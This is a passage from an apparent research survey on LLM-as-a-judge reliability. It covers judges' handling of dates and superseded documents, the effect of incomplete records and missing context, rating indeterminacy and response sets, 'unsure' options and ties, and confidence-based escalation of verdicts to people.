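Relative to how often people agreed with each other, the judges did no worse on timeline than on location. GPT-4o fell 7 points short of human agreement on timeline and 9 on location, while Qwen fell short by 12 and 13 points. People matched each other on timeline only 52% of the time, so the judges' timeline figures alone don't show a failure to handle time.

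In one case, an answer predicted effects over the "next 30–50 years". The human raters chose "yes" because the answer gave a timeline, GPT-4o chose "not applicable" on the grounds that the timeline was too vague, and Qwen chose "no" because the range was not in the abstracts. Qwen's label was correct under the written guidelines. Much of the disagreement on timeline may come from people applying the guidelines differently. The label also only measures whether the abstracts support the answer, so an answer could get a "yes" for advice that is wrong for the time of year.

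None of these four studies keeps the advice the same and changes only the season, so their evidence on season is indirect. A direct test would pair the same spraying recommendation for winter wheat with two copies of the question, one set in October and the other in March, and have agronomists confirm in which month the advice is wrong. The share of pairs in which the judge's verdict changed to match the agronomists' would measure how well the judge uses the season.

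### Replaced internet standards

Shah and colleagues ran a test of this kind on document dates, using RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards and related information. The official index records when a new RFC replaces an old one, so the correct verdicts do not depend on anyone's opinion.

RFC 6312, on mobile networks, came out in July 2011, and RFC 6342 replaced it a month later under the same title. RFC 6312 is therefore the wrong answer if someone asks which document covers the subject as of October 2026, but the right one if they ask about July 2011. For each of 48 replacements, Shah and colleagues wrote one wrong answer and three correct answers.

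| Document cited in the answer | Date in the question | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced document | After the replacement | Fail |
| New document | After the replacement | Pass |
| Replaced document | Before the replacement | Pass |
| Older document that a newer one updates but does not replace | After the update | Pass |

The last type of answer catches judges that object whenever a newer document on the subject exists. Shah and colleagues call it a decoy.

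The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the older and the newer document, but no sentence stating that one replaced the other. GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 outdated citations, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37, and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, caught 31. When the date in the question made the older document correct, Claude wrongly objected to its status in three cases, and the other three judges never did.

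In an earlier pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B received the dates but mostly did not use them. It caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as the stronger judges, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on their date.

Strong models can therefore use a date in the prompt, at least when they only have to compare it with the dates of two documents. A season is harder to use, because the judge also has to know where October falls in the wheat-growing cycle in the farmer's region.

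The judges had to infer the replacement, and they seem to have relied partly on how similar the two documents looked. Every decoy they wrongly rejected had nearly the same title as the newer document. When a replacement had a clearly different title, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15 outdated citations, Gemini caught 11, Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2. Similarity is often a good clue with RFCs, but an amendment to a contract may look nothing like the contract it changes. It is debatable whether some of the rejections were wrong, because the newer document introduces a new version of the protocol, which a reader might reasonably prefer.

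### Gaps in the amendment record

Shah and colleagues then added a line from an amendment record giving the cited document's status on the date in question. With a correct record, Gemma caught 47 of the 48 outdated citations and the other judges caught all of them. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Gemma also stopped rejecting decoys, and Claude rejected four instead of nine. A lookup in the record, with no language model, would have caught all 48 outdated citations and rejected no decoys.

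Real records are seldom complete, so the researchers deleted half of the replacements from this one. For those 24 documents, the record wrongly listed the old RFC as in force. The judges still had both texts. Gemini had caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations using the texts alone, but it caught only one when it was also given the incomplete record.

The table shows the results for different versions of the line. The first number in each cell is how many of the 24 outdated citations the judge caught, and the second is how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly treated as no longer valid.

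| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 5 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

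Every judge caught fewer outdated citations with the incomplete record than with no record. The drop recurred when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the replacements. In that test, Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0. The two halves overlap, so the finding is based on 36 different replacements.

Rewording the line to "No replacement recorded", which is true even when the record has a gap, did not solve the problem. The judges still caught far fewer outdated citations than they did from the texts alone. In two cases, Gemini accepted a citation to the old document when the record listed that document as in force, even though the newer document's title calls the old one "Historic".

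Most of the missed citations passed without any objection. To test whether the judges had detected conflicts but couldn't report them, Shah and colleagues added "record conflict" to the list of reasons a judge could give. Gemini then reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 citations, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. So Gemini had often detected the conflict and passed the answer anyway, but the missing option explains few of the other judges' misses.

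It is debatable whether the judges were wrong to rely on the record. Nothing in the prompt suggested it was incomplete, and relying on it had removed most of the false alarms. A careful lawyer might also rely on an official register, but a lawyer who had read both documents would probably at least mention the contradiction.

### Warning the judge about the record

Three of the four judges did better when the line was presented as an unverified note from an automated tagger, or when a warning was added that the record omits some replacements. With the warning, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught as many outdated citations as from the texts alone, and Gemini caught one fewer. The gains are statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5 but not for Claude, because it had fewer lost catches to recover. Gemma recovered at most 5 of the 13 outdated citations it had caught from the texts.

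The false alarms also returned with the warning. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected eight decoys and Gemini six, as many as each had rejected with the texts alone. The record was correct for every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts each time would have had little reason to reject more decoys after the warning. The three judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts.

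A developer could instead run the judge once with the record and once without it, and fail an answer if either run finds the citation outdated. Shah and colleagues did not test this, but their counts allow a rough estimate. Gemma would catch 36 of the 48 outdated citations, compared with 29 when it gets the record and the warning, but would reject six decoys instead of one. For the other judges, the second run would add almost nothing to what the warning achieves.

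The experiment leaves out some difficulties of real records. Shah and colleagues deleted replacements at random, but a real register is more likely to lack recent changes, which a chatbot with old training data is also likely to miss. Real records can also contain false entries. In a separate case study on Indian rooftop-solar rules, an AI system extracted 186 amendments, and people who checked a random sample of 34 found that five were not changes. The judges in the experiment saw only abstracts, and every error involved a whole document that another had replaced, although many changes to a regulation affect only part of it.

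### Sources that do not contain the answer

A supplied source can be accurate and still not answer the question. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested 20 judges on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers that each come with a source text. The judges were instructed to consider, in order, whether a refusal to answer was justified, which answer was more faithful to the source, which was more complete, and which was more concise. A judge got credit only if it chose the better answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%.

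The best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 55.3%. On the pairs that tested conciseness, it scored 15% for questions and 27% for summaries, probably because judges tend to favour longer answers. Without these pairs, its average is about 67%.

The results on refusals are more relevant to missing context. When the source contained the answer, o1 preferred the real answer over a needless refusal in 96% of cases. When it did not, o1 preferred the correct refusal over an invented answer in only 48% of cases, and no other judge exceeded 52%. In the wheat example, such a judge could prefer a confident spraying recommendation over a correct statement that the crop's growth stage is unknown. Giving the judge only the relevant criterion instead of the whole list helped somewhat on these pairs.

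Judges sometimes made the correct choice without using the source properly. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct choices. Counting only the choices made on the right criterion lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. Judges also tended to do worse with longer sources and longer answers. All 20 judges date from early 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

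The benchmark treats the source as the truth, which causes problems when the right answer depends on the date. One question asks who has the first pick in the NBA draft "this year", and its source covers the 2015 draft. The benchmark prefers the answer that names the Minnesota Timberwolves, which matches the source but would be wrong for someone asking in 2016. A judge can check whether an answer agrees with the source, but it needs the date of the question to tell whether the source is still current.

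### What added context fixes and breaks

Kumar and colleagues varied four inputs to a judge to measure the effect of each. The source text accounted for the whole improvement in finding errors, raising the share found by 32 percentage points. Stating the requirements for the answer reduced false complaints the most, by about 3.6 per error-free answer. A developer should therefore add the source text if the judge misses errors, and the requirements if it complains too much.

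Adding the question improved neither measure. That result probably does not apply to farm advice, where the region or month may appear only in the question.

When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Missing context does more damage when a model revises its answers to satisfy the judge. In a test of instruction following, a program checked answers against constraints from the task, and the first answers met 84% of them. The share fell to 70% after the model revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task. It rose to 87% when the model was told to revise without any feedback, and to 90% when the model was given an exact list of the failed constraints.

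Most real judges see at least the user's request, but a judge that saw the request without the constraints did nearly as much damage as one that did not see the request. On question answering, feedback from a judge without the source also made the answers worse. On arithmetic, the loss was too small to distinguish from noise. Likewise, if a judge that does not know the month criticizes a chatbot's advice on wheat, the chatbot could replace sound advice with a mistake.

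Irrelevant context can be worse than none, including for the models that write the answers. On one set of factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45% correctly with no supporting material, 95% with the right material and 20% with irrelevant material. Llama 3.1 8B answered 32%, 93% and 20% correctly in the same three conditions.

If a chatbot and its judge are given the same faulty context, the judge is unlikely to catch the resulting error. Suppose both use last year's product register, which lists a weedkiller that has since lost its approval. The chatbot recommends the weedkiller, and the judge finds it in the register and passes the answer. An agronomist who has read the notice of withdrawal would fail the answer. Without the register, the judge might at least have flagged a product name it did not recognise.

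## The theory of forced choice when several ratings are reasonable

An agronomist who answers "unsure" when asked whether winter wheat is old enough to spray may need the sowing date. But experts can also be unsure when they have every fact about the case, because a criterion has more than one meaning or the line between "pass" and "fail" is unclear. If the format then forces each grader to pick one verdict, an expert and an LLM judge can disagree even though both consider the same verdicts reasonable.

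### Three reasons to answer "unsure"

Sometimes a rater is unsure because information is missing, as when the agronomist does not know the wheat's growth stage. More information, such as a photo of the field, removes this kind of doubt.

A criterion can also have several readings. Suppose it says that the crop must be old enough to be sprayed "without damage", and the spray will yellow the leaves for a week but not reduce the harvest. The recommendation fails if any visible harm counts as damage and passes if only lost yield counts. A photo would not help here, but the developer who wrote the criterion can say which reading they intended, if they had one in mind.

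Finally, the line between grades can be vague. Weeds grow more slowly as autumn goes on, but there is no particular day when it becomes too late to spray. An agronomist with a complete weather record could still find October 20 borderline. No further fact would change that, so somebody has to choose a cut-off.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, illustrate the difference between ambiguity and vagueness with the words "harmful" and "tall". "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional, reputational or other harm. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. A reader who takes "harmful" to mean emotionally harmful, for example, must still decide how much distress counts. The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*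 makes the same distinction for tasks given to language models. It calls a task ambiguous when the instruction has too little context to show what the speaker meant, and vague when it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call it rating indeterminacy when a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating. They argue that forced choices hide this indeterminacy and can lead developers to select the wrong judge.

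### How identical opinions give different pass rates

Suppose many agronomists grade one spraying recommendation as "pass" or "fail", and a developer runs an LLM judge on it many times. A grader's response set (the verdicts the grader considers reasonable) can be only "pass", only "fail", or both. The distribution θ gives the share of each set. In this example, θ is the same for the agronomists and the judge's runs, with 30% only "pass", 20% only "fail" and 50% both.

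Graders who would accept either verdict still have to pick one. A matrix, F, describes how they do it. Each column is a response set, and each entry is the probability that a grader with that set picks the verdict in that row. Agronomists who are torn pick "pass" 80% of the time, so their matrix is

| Verdict picked | Only "pass" reasonable | Only "fail" reasonable | Either reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
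| Pass | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fail | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The judge picks "pass" only 20% of the time when either verdict is reasonable, so the two numbers in its last column are swapped. Multiplying the matrix by the distribution gives the forced choices that a developer observes:

O = Fθ

Agronomists: share of "pass" = 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.70

Judge: share of "pass" = 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

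The agronomists pass the recommendation 70% of the time and the judge passes it 40% of the time. By majority vote the agronomists pass it and the judge fails it, so a standard validation records a disagreement. The whole gap comes from how they choose between two reasonable ratings, though it makes the judge look strict. Giving the judge a product register or a better reference answer would not close the gap.

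In a preprint of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues present the full model, which adds an error matrix E to account for raters who carelessly overlook a reasonable option or tick an unreasonable one. The forced choices are then O = F(Eθ*), where θ* is the distribution of sets that raters would consistently choose if they worked carefully.

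### How different opinions give identical pass rates

Suppose there is a second judge, B, alongside the original, A. In 70% of its runs, B treats only "pass" as reasonable, and in the other 30% only "fail". Its forced choices are therefore 70% "pass" and 30% "fail", the same as the agronomists', even though half of the agronomists would have accepted either verdict and B never accepts both.

The developer can't detect the difference from the forced choices. Even if the developer knew that torn agronomists pick "pass" 80% of the time, a pass rate of 70% would fit any share of torn agronomists from zero to 87.5%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without careless errors, forced choices determine θ only if the task is fully specified, meaning it has one option for each possible response set.

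They therefore prefer to add the missing option, which for a pass/fail task is a "maybe" that raters must select whenever they consider both verdicts reasonable. The agronomists and judge A would then both return 30% "pass", 20% "fail" and 50% "maybe", and judge B's ratings would visibly differ from theirs. The option needs a clear definition, because if it just says "unsure", some raters may use it for borderline cases and others only when they lack a fact.

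### Collecting and scoring response sets

When a developer cannot add such an option, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking for the response sets directly. In one of their tasks, the judge decides whether a reply in a conversation is understandable. With the forced-choice prompt, it selects the one option that best applies. With the other prompt, it selects all options that could reasonably apply, so it can return "A", "B" or "AB". Each judge answers both prompts ten times per item to estimate how its verdicts are distributed.

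The next step is to calculate, for each verdict, the share of raters whose set includes it. Among the agronomists, "pass" is in 30% + 50% = 80% of the sets and "fail" in 20% + 50% = 70%. The shares add up to more than 100% because torn raters count towards both. A judge's error on an item is the sum of the squared differences between its shares and the experts':

error = (expert "pass" share − judge "pass" share)² + (expert "fail" share − judge "fail" share)²

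Averaging this over all items gives the judge's score, and lower is better.

| Grader | Forced choices that are "pass" | Sets that include "pass" | Sets that include "fail" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agronomists | 70% | 80% | 70% | |
| Judge A | 40% | 80% | 70% | 0 |
| Judge B | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.17 |

Judge B scores higher on forced-choice agreement, but judge A matches the experts' response sets more closely. The difference matters if the developer wants to block every recommendation that at least half of the experts could reasonably fail. According to the agronomists' response sets, 70% of them could reasonably fail this one, so it should be blocked. Judge A's response sets lead to the same decision, but judge B's put the figure at 30%, so the recommendation would get through.

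Judge A is the better choice only if the developer also uses response sets after deploying it. If the developer goes back to asking for a single verdict, Judge A will again fail the recommendation 60% of the time.

### Tests on 11 rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested the theory on 11 rating tasks for properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity, using nine commercial language models as judges (eight in the preprint). For each way of measuring agreement, they tested the top-ranked judge in two practical uses. One was filtering, where the judge should allow and block the same outputs as human raters. The other was estimating how common a property is, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are toxic.

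The judges broke ties very differently. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that picked the negative rating in a forced choice would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges, so a correction worked out for one judge will not suit another.

In the published study, standard validation with forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. This figure is a difference between the selected judges, not an improvement in any judge's accuracy. It probably measures lost consistency with human decisions to allow or block toxic content, as the corresponding figure in the preprint did. Because 31% was the largest loss found, a developer should usually expect a smaller one.

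On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Cohen's kappa and the practical test selected the same judge. On fluency, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet most accurately estimated how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points. In an example on the published study's code page, the best judge, o3-mini, ranks fourth by forced choices.

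The human ratings in these tests are partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed that a certain share of the people who picked the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. They repeated the analysis with different shares, within the range they had measured in the judges. When the assumed share was below about 20 to 30%, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distributions of human and judge ratings instead of two majority votes, did almost as well as response sets. The value of response sets therefore depends on how often real experts find more than one rating reasonable, which we can't learn from these tests. Lay people can also do most of the tasks, and agronomists grading pesticide advice may find several ratings reasonable more or less often.

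The tests also favor response sets by design, because Guerdan and colleagues used response sets to define the correct decision in both practical uses. In the fluency example, they assumed that people never found both ratings reasonable, so the human ratings were the same in both formats, but the judges sometimes accepted both ratings when the prompt allowed it. Part of the benefit therefore comes from testing a judge in the format it will later use, which is sensible but has little to do with how experts think.

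In another experiment, with 50 simulated judges, all the agreement measures selected about equally good judges when people and judges tended to break ties in the same direction. When they tended to break ties in opposite directions, measures based on majority votes selected clearly worse judges. A developer who finds that undecided experts and the judge both lean towards "fail" may therefore gain little from collecting response sets.

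### Cost, effort and the final decision

Response sets may take more work to collect, since the rater has to consider every option. Guerdan, posting as lguerdan on the study's code page, replies that with only two or three options the work may even get easier, because raters no longer agonise over which one to pick. Guerdan adds that it may take longer with many options and that more research is needed. Paying for more raters is probably a bigger expense. In the simulations, one to three ratings per item were too few to select good judges reliably on tasks without a "maybe" option. With that option, one rating per item worked as well as three without it.

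A developer who already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets on about 100 items and use these to correct the rest. In the wheat example, a third of the agronomists who picked "fail" would also have accepted "pass", and 57% of those who picked "pass" would also have accepted "fail". Applying these rates to the forced choices gives the correct figure of 50% torn. In tests by Guerdan and colleagues, this correction worked almost as well as full response sets. But they assumed that the rates were the same for every item in a task, which is doubtful for expert grading. For example, hardly any agronomist who fails an answer for naming a nonexistent product would also accept "pass".

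Experts may also tick both verdicts to save effort. lguerdan argues that careless ratings do little harm when the aim is to rank judges, because all the judges are compared with the same careless experts. This argument is sound unless laziness is widespread. Suppose every careful expert would pass an answer, but lazy experts tick both verdicts. One judge correctly returns only "pass", and a second always returns both. If 30% of the experts are lazy, the correct judge has an error of 0.09 and the second 0.49, so the ranking is still right. If 60% are lazy, the errors are 0.36 and 0.16, so the useless second judge ranks higher. The developer can find out how common laziness is by mixing in answers with only one defensible verdict. The code page recommends such attention checks for anyone who wants to know how good a judge is in absolute terms.

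The developer must eventually release an answer or block it, no matter how many experts are torn. Guerdan and colleagues use a threshold, τ, for the share of experts who must consider "fail" reasonable before an answer is blocked. A developer could set it at 50% for advice on when to water a lawn and at 20% for a pesticide recommendation. The developer makes this decision openly and can change it later without collecting new ratings. With forced choices, each torn expert applies an unwritten rule of their own. The theory does not determine what the threshold should be, and changing it may change which judge ranks highest.

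The method needs a fixed list of options, so it does not apply directly to scores from 1 to 100. It also assumes that all human raters break ties in the same way on a given item. In practice, one agronomist may fail every doubtful pesticide recommendation while a colleague passes them, and the observed 80% would then be an average that matches neither rater's habit.

### When a model settles on one reading

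Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry about ambiguity collapse, which they define as a model producing a single interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people normally discuss and justify a meaning. For example, in 2023 an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

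People and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, so the argument depends on models differing from them, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three ways they do. The same model answers a huge number of questions, so its preferred reading spreads widely. Users tend to treat its reply as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague's. And a ruling from a court or a medical body has named authors and an appeals procedure, which a model's verdict usually lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful, and object only when doing so causes harm, such as hiding reasonable alternatives or replacing the user's values with the model's own.

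The paper offers concepts and examples but does not measure how often judges do this. The Polish medical exams provide some evidence, because judges usually failed answers based on a reasonable but unofficial reading of the question, while the experts nearly always accepted them. But the official answer may have imposed a single reading, so it is unclear how much the judges would have kept to one reading without it.

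If a judge always picks "fail" when it finds both ratings reasonable, the last column of its matrix F contains a 0 and a 1. Its verdicts are consistent from run to run, which a developer could mistake for certainty. Asking for response sets can expose this, since the judges in the tests sometimes returned both ratings when the prompt allowed it. But a response set records only the verdicts. If a judge marks both "pass" and "fail" for the spray that yellows the leaves, the developer still doesn't know that the dispute is about the word "damage". To fix the criterion, the developer also needs to ask the judge and the experts which reading supports each verdict.

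### Thin evidence needs a separate answer

The framework is designed for multiple readings and vague criteria. On the code page, lguerdan lists the sources of indeterminacy as missing cultural or linguistic context, imprecise definitions and fundamental disagreement among raters. The mathematics would also work for a response set from an agronomist who doesn't know the growth stage, because θ doesn't include the reason a rater is undecided. But the instruction in the prompt is to select every option that fits "different plausible interpretations of the rating criteria", and an agronomist who has only one interpretation but is missing a fact would not know which options to select.

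The scoring would also reward the wrong behavior. Suppose all the agronomists mark both verdicts because nobody told them when the farmer sowed the wheat. A judge that looks up the sowing date and correctly returns only "fail" gets an error of 1, while a judge that returns both verdicts without looking it up gets a perfect 0. There is still a right verdict when information is missing, and a judge should get credit for finding it or for asking the farmer. A developer therefore needs a separate "not enough information" option for these cases, and should compare response sets only when the experts and the judge have the same facts.

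## Experiments with an "unsure" option and with passing cases to people

An "unsure" option helps only if the judge uses it on the right items. In some experiments, models picked a side where people were split, and in others they answered "unknown" where people had chosen an answer. A developer can also decide which verdicts to accept, keeping only the judge's most confident ones and passing the other items to a stronger judge or a person.

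### Ties and "unknown" answers

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions that people disagree on, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models first answered the questions themselves and could call a question debatable. Another copy of each model then wrote two short texts, one arguing for each side, and the model judged between them, with the option of declaring a tie.

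The share of neutral responses was lower when the models judged than when they answered, by 72 to 96 percentage points on matters of taste, unsolved questions and public controversies, and by 34 to 69 points on moral dilemmas. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the models' neutrality may be only a facade.

The experiment doesn't quite support that, because the judging prompt asked about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. A judge could prefer the better-argued text without taking a side on the question, as a person comparing two essays might. When GPT-4o judged bare answers such as "yes" and "no", it was extremely neutral, which suggests it had been comparing the arguments.

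A judge's tie rate is also a poor measure of how many pairs are really equal. In a version where two models debated before a third judged, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties in about 10% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in over 60%. These rates hardly changed when different models debated.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, found almost the opposite problem. Ten newer models answered 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the opinion relied on a law's text or its purpose. Each question had two opposing answers and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three annotators with legal training answered the same questions.

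Seven of the ten models most often disagreed with people by answering "unknown" where a person had picked a side. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 most often disagreed by picking the opposite side. All ten models answered "unknown" more often when the annotators were split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers, which is how an "unsure" option should work.

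Zheng and colleagues consider most of these mismatches mild, because the model answered "unknown" instead of misreading the opinion. That is true if someone checks the item afterwards. But if the developer's software counts "unknown" as a pass, that answer does as much damage as a wrong verdict.

The two studies are hard to compare because a tie means two texts are equally good, while "unknown" means the model can't tell. Also, the models in the legal study were labelling documents, not grading answers.

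### Labels that judges leave unused

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) ran a test closer to grading. The judges received a claim with evidence collected by human annotators, and returned "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time, so the dataset's label was "conflicting".

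On 150 claims labelled "conflicting", four judges still returned "supports" or "refutes" in 21% to 48% of cases, even though the prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three worked examples. With a prompt that explained each label only briefly, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

| Judge | Took a side on conflicting claims: detailed / plain prompt | Wrongly returned "conflicting" on one-sided claims: detailed / plain prompt |
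|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% / 63% | 9% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% / 64% | 5% / 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% / 63% | 4% / 2% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% / 59% | 18% / 3% |

The figures show that the detailed prompt made every judge use the "conflicting" label more, including where it was wrong, although Xu writes in one passage that it led to fewer false "conflicting" labels. For Claude, the benefit still outweighed the added false labels. Mistral's low first figure came with a false label on almost one in five one-sided claims.

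The judges also took a side on 9% to 29% of the claims that lacked enough evidence. Retrieving more documents could help with those claims but not with the conflicting ones, because the judge already had the evidence for both sides.

When Xu asked the judges separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, they often recognised the conflict. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude for 28 of 45, and both quoted a passage for each side. The direct question may have prompted them to look for a conflict they had not considered while grading. When GPT-5.6 Terra had to list the evidence for each side before giving its verdict, it took a side on 18% of conflicting claims instead of 29%, but its false "conflicting" labels rose from 9% to 20%.

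The labels are doubtful. When two reviewers independently labelled 20 of the claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with no overlap. Some verdicts Xu counts as wrong may therefore be defensible. The comparison between prompts is more reliable, since it uses the same claims and labels for both.

### Winners with nearly equal scores

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) is often cited as an argument against forced choices. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair, and also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges kept picking winners. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate differences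 in quality that the scores barely show.

The judges could declare a tie, so they were not forced to choose. On one pair, 56% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, which would be impossible with only two outcomes. The scores are also weaker evidence of equal quality than they seem. Yagubyan's significance test compared all the answers by one model with all the answers by the other, so it would find no difference if each model were clearly better on half the tasks. Averages of 50 scores are also fairly precise, and with the spread that Yagubyan reports, a gap of 0.36 points on a single pair would usually be a real difference in how the judge scores the two answers.

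The repeated runs are more useful than the scores. A developer who runs a judge once can't tell whether it would give the same verdict 50 times out of 50 or only 28 times. In this experiment, a majority vote of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 runs 95% of the time. The study has no human ratings, so we can't tell whether the majority was right.

### A tie-break written into the prompt

Some prompts force a choice. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of travel plans from the booking company Trip.com. In one of its tests, an LLM judge compares two itineraries, first on hard requirements such as opening hours and then on quality and the traveller's preferences. If the two are hard to tell apart, the judge must "choose the clearer and more executable one", and it may output only "Route A" or "Route B".

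This instruction is a written version of the tie-breaking habits that Guerdan and colleagues model. With it, a developer knows which way undecided verdicts lean, but can't tell from the output which verdicts were tie-breaks.

The same models also scored each itinerary separately from 0 to 100, so two plans could tie. The last column gives a rough estimate of how accurate the forced choices were on the tied pairs, assuming that each judge did equally well on the other pairs in both formats.

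| Judge | Pairs with equal scores | Agreement with experts on the other pairs | Agreement on all pairs when forced to choose | Implied agreement on the tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 57% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 61% | 60% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 61% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6% | 55% | 54% | 53% |

When the judges were forced to choose on the tied pairs, their verdicts were about as accurate as chance. The travel experts had a majority preference on every one of these pairs, because Qu and colleagues had excluded pairs without one. The judges were therefore missing a difference that most of the experts saw. Even on the pairs the judges could separate, their agreement with the experts stayed below 72%, the rate at which two experts agreed with each other.

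Forcing can also turn a guess into a systematic error. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) tested judges that had to give their verdict as the first word. On 924 pairs of answers, the judges would not otherwise have started with a verdict. Swapping the two answers changed the forced verdict on 90% of these pairs, which means the judge chose the same position both times. When the judges could write out their response, the swap changed the verdict on 48%, about the rate expected from coin tosses. The judges did not know which answer was better in either format, but only the forced format produced a strong preference for one position.

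### How selective judging works

In selective judging, the developer decides which verdicts count, using a confidence score and a set of items that experts have already labelled.

1. The judge grades the labelled items and produces a confidence score for each verdict.
2. For each possible threshold, the developer counts how often the verdicts at or above it disagree with the experts.
3. The developer picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate is safely below a chosen limit.
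4. On new items, verdicts at or above the threshold stand. Below it, the judge abstains or the item goes to a stronger judge or a person.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) worked out a statistical guarantee for this in *Trust or Escalate*. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, restate the procedure and build on it. The developer first chooses α, the error rate to tolerate, and δ, the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. For a threshold λ, the observed error rate is

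R̂(λ) = verdicts with confidence ≥ λ that disagree with the human label / all verdicts with confidence ≥ λ

This rate may be low by luck, so the procedure replaces it with an upper confidence limit, R̂⁺(λ), calculated from the binomial distribution. It starts at a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and lowers it step by step for as long as R̂⁺(λ) is at most α. For the final threshold, the following then holds with probability of at least 1 − δ:

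P(judge agrees with the human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

In the full system, a cheap judge evaluates each item first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the item goes to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. The system abstains if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers to farmers' questions and matches the agronomists on 800. The developer keeps the judge's 600 most confident verdicts, 92% of which are right, and passes the other 400 cases to people.

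| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 552 | 48 | 600 |
| Passed on | 248 | 152 | 400 |
| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The error rate among the judge's verdicts falls from 20% to 8%. If agronomists regrade the 400 items, they correct 152 errors and repeat 248 verdicts that were already right, so they read about 2.6 answers for each error they correct.

The developer observed an error rate of 8% (48 errors in 600 verdicts), but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 10.1%, so a developer who wanted to guarantee a rate below 10% would have to raise the threshold slightly. With only 100 labelled answers, 60 kept verdicts and 5 errors, the observed rate would be almost the same, but the upper limit would be about 17%.

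### Errors made with confidence

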